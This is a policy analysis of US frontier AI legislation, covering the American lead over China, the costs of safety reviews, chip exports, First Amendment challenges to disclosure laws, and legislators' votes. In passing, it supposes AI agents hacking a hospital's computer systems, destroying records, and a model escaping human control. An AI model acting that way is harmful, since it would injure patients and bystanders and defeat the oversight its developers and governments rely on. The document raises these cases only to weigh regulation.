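Most start-ups would avoid the cost of compliance because the state laws impose their heavier duties only on large companies. The companies that give the United States its lead can afford the legal costs.

The leading American developers already do much of this work to comply with the European Union's AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models, generally those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must test for and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models against theft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code on how to comply, under which they write a safety framework and send regulators a report on each model. For these companies,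 SB 53 mostly means adapting and publishing documents they would have to write anyway. A yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois would add more work.

Critics of regulation reply that Europe has few leading AI companies and is a poor example to follow. But Europe was behind before the EU AI Act existed, so the Act can't be the original reason for its lag.

### How long is the American lead?

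Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the gap with an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. If the open model must have the higher score, the gap grows to six months.

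The average difference in score was 8 points. Epoch AI also finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Four months is therefore a low estimate even on Epoch AI's own data.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. Open models had been 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 did as well on short tasks as American models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched only a model from almost seven months earlier. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor,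 GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind on a separate index of cyber skills.

Neither Epoch AI's May figure nor AISI's directly measures how far China is behind the United States. Epoch AI's figure compares open models with closed ones, regardless of country. Its separate comparison of the two countries found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. AISI tested only hacking, and warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in ability that two American models made in April.

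Both figures also leave out models that companies have not released. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the American lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. Developers can also tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones.

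Other evidence suggests a closer race. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. The contradiction is smaller than it seems, because a small difference in scores can take months to close. On Epoch AI's index, 8 points is only about 5% of the leading model's score. Interconnects AI objects that comparisons by Epoch AI and the U.S. testing office CAISI are incomplete because both run models in simple setups, without the coding tools that developers trained them to use.

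A lead of four to nine months is short enough to lose, but it is less clear how long a lead would satisfy people who make this argument. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian recalls asking people in Washington how far ahead the country had to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead is long enough, the argument rules out regulation whatever the evidence shows.

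### A two-week review

If the United States is four months ahead, a single two-week government review before a model's release would reduce that lead from about 120 days to 106. On Epoch AI's index, two weeks equals about half a point of the 8-point gap.

If the government reviews every release, the effect on the lead depends on whether the developer keeps training its next model during the review. If it does, each model comes out two weeks late, but the delays do not add up, and the lead stays at 106 days. If it has to stop work during each review, it loses another 14 days every time, and the lead is gone by the ninth release, which takes a little over two years at four releases a year. A law could avoid this by letting training continue during the review.

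Even the 14 days may be too high, because Chinese developers learn from American models. One method is distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one. IFP estimates, from little evidence, that distillation has erased about half of the 13-month lead that computing power should give the United States. If an American company delays a model's release by two weeks, its Chinese competitors must wait two more weeks to copy it. ChinaTalk concludes that release delays would probably preserve the true lead and might widen it. Limits on how much computing power American companies could use would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

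Representative Greg Casar makes the same argument for his proposed pause. "Chinese models currently get trained on American models", he says in MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, so a pause would "actually slow China down as well". That is plausible for a short pause, but in a long one Chinese developers could still make progress on their own after they ran out of new American models to copy.

### What China is doing

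Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said at the same event that it was "extremely naive" to expect China to follow an American example. He is probably right that China would not slow down just because the United States did.

China does regulate AI. Since August 2023, a company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion has had to undergo a government security assessment and register its algorithm. A Chinese chatbot can therefore face an official check before launch that no American law requires. But the rules mainly concern what a service tells the public, especially about politics, and they exempt research and products not offered to the Chinese public. They show that China will accept some delay for political control, but they don't show whether it would do the same to prevent a catastrophe.

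During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and announced a continuing dialogue on AI. The channel could help if, for example, an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computer systems and Beijing took it for a deliberate attack. It doesn't limit what either country may build. Trump was unenthusiastic about even these steps, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. He asked, "Why would I want to do anything?", giving as his reason that the United States was leading.

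Some Democrats want more, and Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on standards for developing and testing frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggested starting with a shared way to define urgent safety concerns and with joint access to safety research. These are easier to agree on than a slowdown because neither side would have to trust the other to stop work.

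### Chips and stolen models

If computing power explains most of the American lead, selling chips to China matters far more than the cost of safety reports. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba half as many, although the Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies. If all 880,000 were H200s running at their rated speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about a day and a half.

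None of the approved chips had shipped as of May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. On 16 November, Commerce issued a rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries' data centers. House leaders of both parties support adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them.

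An administration that approves the sale of 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers is in a weak position to argue that competition with China rules out a two-week safety review. Someone who opposes both chip sales and safety rules can make that argument consistently.

Some safety rules would protect the American lead over China. If Chinese spies copy a model's weights, the United States loses its lead on that model. With a lead of 120 days, a rule that delayed a release by 14 days would save as many expected days of lead as it lost if it lowered the chance of such a theft by about 12 percentage points (14 ÷ 120). Most security measures would not delay a release. The FRONTIER Act's duty to report stolen weights would give the government a chance to respond before the thieves used the model. The Risk Evaluation Act might make theft easier, since it provides for collecting weights but has no rules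 for protecting them.

The China AI Power Report Act would give Congress a yearly comparison of American and Chinese chips, data centers and models for three years. Senators Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Mark Warner proposed it in August 2026 as part of a package of four bills, according to Siasat's *US senators target China tech loopholes*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved its own version by 47 votes to 0.

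### The developers' own pauses

The leading companies have shown that they can tolerate some delay. OpenAI announced on 25 September 2026 that it would pause training its latest model (Rugaber, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). Three days later it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the company was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model".

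David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, thinks a law is unnecessary. He wrote that companies worried about their unreleased models should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He also suspects the companies of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals.

A company can stop by itself, but it alone bears the losses while its competitors take its customers. It can also stop at a convenient time and resume whenever it likes. OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that a short delay would not ruin a leading developer. They don't show that every developer would pause when it should, or that a delay would do as little harm if officials chose the timing.

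### Is losing the lead worse?

Suppose that losing the lead would cost the United States $5 trillion. A rule that raised the chance of losing it by 1 percentage point would have an expected cost of $50 billion. To justify that cost, the rule would have to lower the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 5 percentage points, which few rules could do. But if the rule raised the chance of losing the lead by only 0.01 points, lowering the chance of catastrophe by 0.05 points would be enough. So even someone who accepts Cruz's view of the stakes should support a rule that noticeably reduces risk and causes almost no delay.

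Trump's phrase "whoever wins" also implies that the race has an end. If AI keeps improving steadily and ideas keep spreading, a country a few months behind can stay close to the leader, as China has since 2023 without catching up. A short lead would be decisive if AI began to improve itself so quickly that other countries could no longer catch up. But developers would then also have the least time to notice that they were losing control, and an American model that escaped control would be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one. Casar compares the race to a car speeding toward a cliff and says that "if you win the race, you fall off the edge of the cliff".

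A more practical objection is that American rules can't prevent a catastrophe caused with a Chinese model. If open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove, are 4 to 7 months behind, safeguards on an American model keep a dangerous ability from criminals for only about that long. Those months are still useful, because banks and hospitals can use the American model to find and fix security weaknesses before attackers have one as good. This is a reason to value the lead, but also to use it for safety work.

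### Which bills would cost the most time?

| Law or proposal | How long a finished model might have to wait | Effect on a 120-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | No waiting period | Almost none |
| FRONTIER Act audits | No waiting period | Almost none |
| Warner's testing bill | 21 days | Up to about a sixth of the lead |
| Cantwell's framework | Until an auditor verifies the safeguards | Depends on the auditor's speed |
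| FRONTIER Act emergency order | Up to 135 days, then renewable | Could exceed the lead, for one model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Until a new department is ready | Could exceed the lead, for the whole industry |

The argument from competition with China is therefore weak against disclosure and audits. It has some force against testing before release, particularly if the government has too few testers and reviews run late. An emergency order could make one company lose its whole lead, but its American competitors could keep working. Strict liability imposes no waiting period, though it might lead a developer to hold back a model for longer than any of the testing bills would.

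The argument is strongest against the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that American companies could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems until the new department was ready. Chinese developers could continue. American companies could still train models below the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations. That is enough to train a model like Kimi K2.5, a leading Chinese open model from January 2026, which Epoch AI estimates took 5.8 × 10^24 operations. But a pause with no end date could easily last longer than four months, or even nine. Casar wants to pair the pause with a verifiable treaty with China, but his bill would begin it without waiting for one.

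## The argument from free expression

The First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, and courts can strike down a state or federal law that does so. Opponents of AI regulation use it to make three claims. The first is that a law requiring a company to publish a safety plan forces the company to speak. The second is that a model's code, weights or outputs are themselves speech, so the government may not license or suspend them. The third is the political claim that officials will use safety rules to control what chatbots tell people.

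### When may a state make a company speak?

Freedom of speech includes a right to stay silent, yet governments have long required nutrition labels and safety warnings. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that courts judge such requirements by one of three tests:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually fails.
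- The *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test is the most lenient. It allows required statements that are factual and uncontroversial, if they reasonably serve a substantial interest and do not burden the company too much.

The lenient test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisement. The lawyer had promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs, and the Court let Ohio require him to add that fact. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court declined to apply the lenient test to a California law that ordered clinics opposed to abortion to tell patients about free or low-cost state services that included it. The Court was stricter because abortion was a controversial topic,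 even though the notice was accurate.

Courts have since found statements about non-political subjects controversial too. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts struck down required warnings that two chemicals, acrylamide and glyphosate, might cause cancer, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Scientists also disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so a developer could make the same argument.

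The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, considered a different kind of disclosure in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California's AB 587 required large social media companies to report how their rules addressed hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. They also had to report how much content they had flagged in each category, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*. Judge Milan Smith's opinion reversed a lower court that had refused to block the law. The panel applied strict scrutiny because the reports made companies address politically charged topics in the state's terms. But it suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies.

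Eric Goldman, a law professor, thinks the court focused too much on whether the reports were commercial. In his blog post *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), he argues that the real problem was making publishers answer questions about their editorial choices, which pressures them to change those choices. If he is right, a state has more freedom to ask how a developer protects its model weights than which political opinions its chatbot won't express.

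The decision most relevant to safety plans is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case about climate disclosures. On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and the energy they buy. It treated those figures as facts about the business and applied the intermediate test. But it ruled that the state probably could not make companies publish reports on the financial risks they faced from climate change. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court objected that these reports required predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm, as well as value judgments on a contested political subject, within a framework set by the state.

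One of the three judges would also have blocked the requirement to report emissions, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). The ruling is preliminary, as The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) notes, and the lower court has not yet decided whether the laws are constitutional.

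### xAI's suits against California and Colorado

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is testing how these rules apply to AI by challenging California's AB 2013. The law requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary covers 12 topics, including where the data came from, how much there is, and whether it includes copyrighted material. xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law compelled it to speak and discriminated against its viewpoint, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. It also claimed that disclosing its trade secrets would destroy its property and that the law was too vague.

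Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. In extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he reasons that the summaries are probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models. xAI said California's real aim was to change its models' opinions by exposing biased data. He replied that the language about bias came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the law itself was meant to influence what models say. Applying the intermediate test, he concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to.

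xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). Not all free-speech advocates agree with the company. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which that free-speech group defended the idea of transparency laws, arguing that AI companies control information the public needs. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the required summary to an ingredient label.

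The appeals judges appeared skeptical of xAI's challenge at a hearing on 18 November, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). They had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

The company's other suit, filed in April 2026, challenged Colorado's act on discrimination by AI systems. xAI said the act forced developers to build "state-enforced orthodoxy" about diversity into their products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department's own claim, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues'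 *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), was that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making developers discriminate in some cases and allowing them to in others, to promote diversity. The court had still not decided xAI's speech claim when Colorado replaced the act in May.

Neither case settles how courts would treat a frontier safety law. AB 2013 requires companies to disclose facts about data they have already used, so it is easier to defend than a duty to publish risk assessments. Colorado's act was harder to defend because it concerned how a system should treat different groups, a politically disputed subject that SB 53 does not regulate.

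Transformer warns that a broad ruling for xAI could still endanger SB 53 and its equivalents in New York and Illinois. A ruling based only on trade secrets would matter less, since SB 53 lets companies redact them.

### Is a safety framework factual, commercial and uncontroversial?

SB 53 requires several kinds of disclosure, and a court could uphold some while striking down others.

| What a developer must disclose | Closest precedent | Risk in court |
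|---|---|---|
| A model's release date and intended uses | Emissions figures in the climate case | Low |
| Safety incidents that have happened | Emissions figures in the climate case | Low |
| How it protects model weights and uses outside evaluators | Existing policies, which *X Corp.* suggested a state could ask for | Fairly low |
| Its assessment of catastrophic risk | Risk reports in the climate case | High |

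A catastrophic risk assessment combines facts, such as a model's score of 70 out of 100 on questions about growing dangerous viruses, with predictions, such as whether someone could use those answers to kill 50 people. But a company's tests of its own product provide much firmer evidence than guesses about future climate laws. California can also point out that SB 53 lets companies choose their own methods and reach their own conclusions. A developer that considered the danger exaggerated could explain why in its framework.

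The FRONTIER Act would be more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks. Requirements to describe tests and security measures would be fairly safe from such a challenge. A requirement to discuss how AI might disempower humanity would look more like making companies comment on a public controversy.

Whether a framework is commercial speech is also uncertain. Judge Bernal's reasoning helps California, since a bank choosing a model clearly has an interest in knowing whether the model might escape control or be stolen. But frontier laws mainly protect bystanders, who buy nothing from the developer. Information about a model used only inside the company has even less to do with a sale. SB 53 keeps summaries of the risks from internal use confidential, so the company doesn't have to speak to the public, but the duty to produce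 them may still be unconstitutional. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that companies write child-safety reports and give them to the Attorney General on request.

Catastrophic risk from AI is a less divisive subject than abortion, because hardly anyone favors helping terrorists make a biological weapon. The dispute is over how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. If any scientific disagreement makes a disclosure controversial, states could require warnings only after the evidence was overwhelming. That would be a poor rule for new technology, though the cancer cases give developers some support for it.

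If a court applied strict scrutiny, California could argue that preventing mass deaths is as compelling as any interest a government has. It would still have to explain why developers' frameworks must be public. Developers would say that voluntary publication is less restrictive and that most of them already publish. In the climate case, the court treated voluntary disclosure as a reasonable alternative. California could answer that a company can abandon a voluntary promise, and that outsiders need the framework to notice when a company breaks it.

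### Are code, weights and outputs speech?

A law that blocks speech before it occurs is a prior restraint, and courts presume it unconstitutional. A licensing requirement can be one too, because the speaker must wait for an official's permission. Whether this doctrine limits AI licenses and shutdown orders depends partly on whether a model is speech.

The best-known precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption software as a potential weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, needed an export license to publish an encryption program's source code (its human-readable instructions) on the internet. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled that the license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion and applicants no reliable way to get a prompt hearing before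 a judge.

The panel relied on the fact that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, and it did not decide that all software is speech. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the rehearing never produced a ruling. No court therefore has to follow *Bernstein*, though other judges may find its reasoning persuasive.

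Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs for his course. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. But it said that code also performs functions, such as scrambling messages, so the government could regulate it if the rules survived intermediate scrutiny. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that standard.

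These cases are hard to apply to model weights. A programmer can learn an idea by reading source code, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. Researchers do study weights, though, and publish them to share results. A court might protect the article describing a model and the code that trained it, but give less protection to the weights, whose main purpose is to run a machine.

Outputs look more like ordinary speech because they consist of words. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the suit over a teenager's suicide, the chatbot's maker argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Judge Anne Conway was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, but she left the question open. She also let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. Her ruling does not bind other courts because she is a trial judge.

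The better argument may be the one based on users' right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, although its foreign authors may have had no constitutional rights. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's users might have a right to its answers even if the chatbot has no right to speak.

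### Licenses and shutdown orders

A company could challenge an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act on free expression grounds. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a film licensing system only if the censor went to court quickly, a judge decided promptly, and any restraint in the meantime was brief. Under the Act, a company could challenge the law itself immediately but might wait 45 days for a judge to consider whether its model was dangerous. Anthropic's proposal to make the government ask a judge first would come much closer to meeting the *Freedman* requirements.

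The reason for an order would matter too. Nobody has a First Amendment right to break into a hospital's computers, so an order to stop an AI agent from hacking would be fairly easy to defend. An order against a chatbot that explains how to make nerve gas would be harder to defend because it targets what the chatbot says, though the government might still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress ban giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, including advice on peaceful methods. But that law covered advice coordinated with listed groups, while a chatbot gives advice to people it has no connection with.

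A 1979 case shows why frontier AI laws exclude information that is already public. A judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after other publications had printed similar information. The exclusion in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act protects most ordinary answers about chemistry and biology. It is harder to apply when a model combines scattered public facts into working instructions, because the combination may not be public.

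The registration duties in Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act resemble a license, but under the FRONTIER Act officials could not refuse a filing because of a model's opinions. The Sanders-Casar bill would require a department's approval before a model's release, which is much closer to the system in *Bernstein*.

### The fear of political censorship

Part of the conservative case against AI safety rules is that officials could use them to pressure companies without going to court. If a regulator that can delay a product worth billions of dollars expresses concern about a chatbot's answers on immigration, the company may change them to stay on good terms, even without an order. AEI, a free-market think tank, quotes a similar complaint about California's AB 587 from the technology writer Mike Masnick, who called transparency "a weapon to pressure companies" over content the state disliked.

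President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws, Executive Order 14365, adopts part of this argument. It directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws that make models alter their "truthful outputs", citing Colorado's discrimination act as an example. The theory is that a model adjusted to produce equal results for different groups may have to give false answers. Supporters of such laws reply that a prediction based on biased data isn't truthful to begin with, so someone has to decide which answer is accurate.

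Taken literally, the phrase would also cover some safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. A correct recipe for nerve gas is a truthful output, and a law requiring a chatbot to withhold it would alter that output. SB 53 avoids this problem because it does not require companies to make their models refuse particular questions.

The administration also has preferences about what models say. Another Trump order from July 2025 directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality." The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, but officials must still judge which answers are neutral. A company may also change its public product to keep a federal contract. Concern about political pressure should therefore apply to both political parties.

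The text of the frontier laws gives officials little basis for restricting a model because of the viewpoints in its output. California's definition of catastrophic risk omits misinformation, hate speech and bias. None of the duties in SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 depends on the political viewpoint of a model's output. The FRONTIER Act uses a similar definition, so an order to suspend a model for its output about vaccines would be unlawful. Officials might still invent a safety reason, and a company might find it hard to prove that they had done so.

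Some other bills leave more room for abuse. Senator Warner's testing bill covers models skilled at tasks that pose a serious risk to public health, and an official might decide that persuading people to refuse vaccines is such a task. The danger is limited because the guidance that follows a test is not binding. The Risk Evaluation Act counts significant erosion of civil liberties as an adverse incident, and members of either party could accuse a chatbot favored by the other of causing it. Congress could narrow both bills by adopting California's definition of catastrophic risk.

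Redaction that protects a company's security details can also hide political pressure. If an official privately asked an auditor to examine how a model discussed elections, the public might never learn of it. Congress could require agencies to record every request to change a model's behavior and publish the records with sensitive details removed.

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act provided for a study of government pressure on AI companies. The study could show how common such pressure is, but it would not stop officials from applying it. Companies can already sue over coercion. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a New York regulator could not use threats against insurers to punish the National Rifle Association for its views. But a company that needs its next approval from the same regulator may decide not to sue, which is a good reason to give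 officials narrow powers.

### Which instruments are most exposed?

| Rank | Instrument | Main First Amendment problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prohibition and approval before release | Blocks a model before anyone has shown that it is dangerous |
| 2 | Government orders to stop a model | Cuts off users, possibly before a judge reviews the facts |
| 3 | Public disclosure | Makes companies publish predictions about a disputed risk |
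| 4 | Outside audits | Makes companies publish criticism of themselves |
| 5 | Liability | May punish a developer for a model's words |

If models are speech, prohibition is the hardest policy to defend, because it would stop the most speech on the weakest evidence about any particular model. A stop order is easier to defend because it targets one model and requires a finding of imminent danger. It would be easier still to defend if a judge reviewed it promptly.

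An audit mostly requires a company to open its records, which raises questions about privacy and searches more than about speech. A requirement to publish the results is more vulnerable to a free speech challenge. Sokhansanj and Arnold observe that judges seem warier of disclosures that undercut a company's own message, as a published audit would if it were critical. A court could strike down the duty to publish while leaving the audit and the report to the government in place.

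Liability is least open to a First Amendment challenge when an AI agent causes harm through an action, such as destroying a hospital's records, and more open to one when the harm comes from words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable for a mushroom guide whose errors had made two readers gravely ill. But in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. A developer that carelessly released a dangerous chatbot would fall between these two cases.

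This ranking assumes that courts will give models at least some protection as speech. If they decided that weights and outputs were not speech, prohibition and stop orders would face little First Amendment risk, and public disclosure would move to the top. A safety framework consists of a company's own words, so its protection does not depend on whether models count as speech. Courts will also probably rule on disclosure first, because state laws already require it and the Ninth Circuit is considering xAI's appeal.

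## How legislators divide

Both parties include supporters and opponents of frontier AI rules, so a legislator's party is a weak guide to how they would vote. Recorded votes and bill sponsorship are better evidence. Most of these votes took place in state legislatures, because neither chamber of Congress appears to have held a recorded vote on any of the federal frontier AI bills.

### The recorded votes

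Published vote totals often leave out party, but combined with seat counts they still show the minimum number of votes a bill received from each party. If Democrats hold 40 seats and a bill gets 52 votes, at least 12 Republicans must have voted for it.

| Measure | Chamber and date | Yes–No | Votes in favor by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | California Senate, May 2024 | 32–1 | Could all be Democrats, who held 32 seats |
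| SB 1047 | California Assembly, August 2024 | 48–15 | Mostly Democrats |
| SB 53, early version | California Senate, May 2025 | 37–0 | 27 Democrats, all 10 Republicans |
| SB 53, final version | California Assembly, September 2025 | 59–7 | 55 Democrats, 4 of 20 Republicans |
| SB 53, final version | California Senate, September 2025 | 29–8 | Could all be Democrats, who held 30 seats |
| RAISE Act, original version | New York Senate, June 2025 | 58–1 | At least 17 of 22 Republicans |
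| RAISE Act, original version | New York Assembly, June 2025 | 119–22 | At least 16 of 47 Republicans |
| SB 315 | Illinois Senate, 2026 | 52–5 | At least 12 of 19 Republicans |
| SB 315 | Illinois House, 2026 | 110–0 | At least 32 of 40 Republicans |
| Removal of the moratorium on state AI laws | U.S. Senate, July 2025 | 99–1 | All 47 Democrats and independents, 52 of 53 Republicans |

SB 1047 divided Democrats. CalMatters (2024) reported that the Assembly passed it 48 to 15. Democrats held 62 of the 80 seats, so at least 14 of them did not vote for it. Other accounts of the same vote range from 41 in favor (KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*) to 49 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office). Assembly members can add their votes after the result is clear, which probably explains the difference.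 A bill needs 41 votes to pass, so an early count of 41 would also explain why ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* said the bill "squeaked by".

Many Republicans avoided taking a position. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) shows all eight Democrats on an Assembly committee voting for SB 1047 and all three Republicans absent. On the Assembly floor, a bill needs a majority of all members, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote, and the number of recorded noes can understate the opposition. One Republican, Devon Mathis, spoke for the bill, saying that large technology companies should follow some kind of rule, "not a lot, but something".

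All ten Republican senators joined the Senate's unanimous vote for SB 53 in May, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis (2025), but that was before Wiener expanded the bill to cover developers' safety plans. Their support had mostly gone by September, when the Senate's final vote was 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). The eight opponents were probably Republicans. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists four Republicans among the bill's supporters in the Assembly, Diane Dixon, Jeff Gonzalez, Natasha Johnson and Kate Sanchez.

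Most California Republicans declined to support their state's bill, but Republicans in New York and Illinois supported stricter ones. New York Republicans voted on the original RAISE Act, which still barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Few frontier developers have their headquarters in New York or Illinois, which may have made the choice easier. Members of a small minority also risk little by voting for a bill that will pass without them.

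The U.S. Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina casting the only vote to keep it. The vote shows that almost no senator would defend that particular moratorium in that bill once it was going to lose, but not that 99 senators opposed preemption. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn collapsed, and he kept working for a national standard afterwards.

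The House's 215-to-214 vote in May 2025 for the budget bill containing the moratorium does not show that 215 members wanted to stop state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known the moratorium was in it.

### Authors of the audit bills

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's proposal to trade preemption for federal oversight drew early support from both parties. Two Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and two Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California, supported their June draft, according to the Washington Examiner. By mid-November the FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties, Crowell & Moring reports. With Obernolte, that is 12 of the House's 435 members, or under 3%.

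Counting sponsors understates support, since many members vote for bills they never sponsor. But support for preempting state laws in exchange for a federal standard is fragile. In June, Trahan told Hendrix, "I will preempt, but only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard". She called preemption without such a standard a moratorium. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission, who include Ted Lieu, replied that the draft could not be the basis for "productive dialogue". NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that the audits could expose trade secrets.

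Trahan's November revision lets stricter state laws stand, a concession to her Democratic critics. According to Lau and colleagues, it also adds disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. Both changes make the bill easier for Democrats to support and give Obernolte less of what he wanted.

A wider group may form around the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House. Its co-chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Lieu. More than two dozen members have joined. The caucus plans to help write bills and to assess AI incidents quickly for Congress, but its members do not have to support audits, a kill switch or any other policy.

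### Supporters of testing and liability

Josh Hawley has worked with a different Democrat on each of three bills: Richard Blumenthal on government testing, Dick Durbin on product liability and Chris Murphy on hacking by AI agents. These senators distrust what the companies say about their own products and would rather rely on federal laboratories or the courts.

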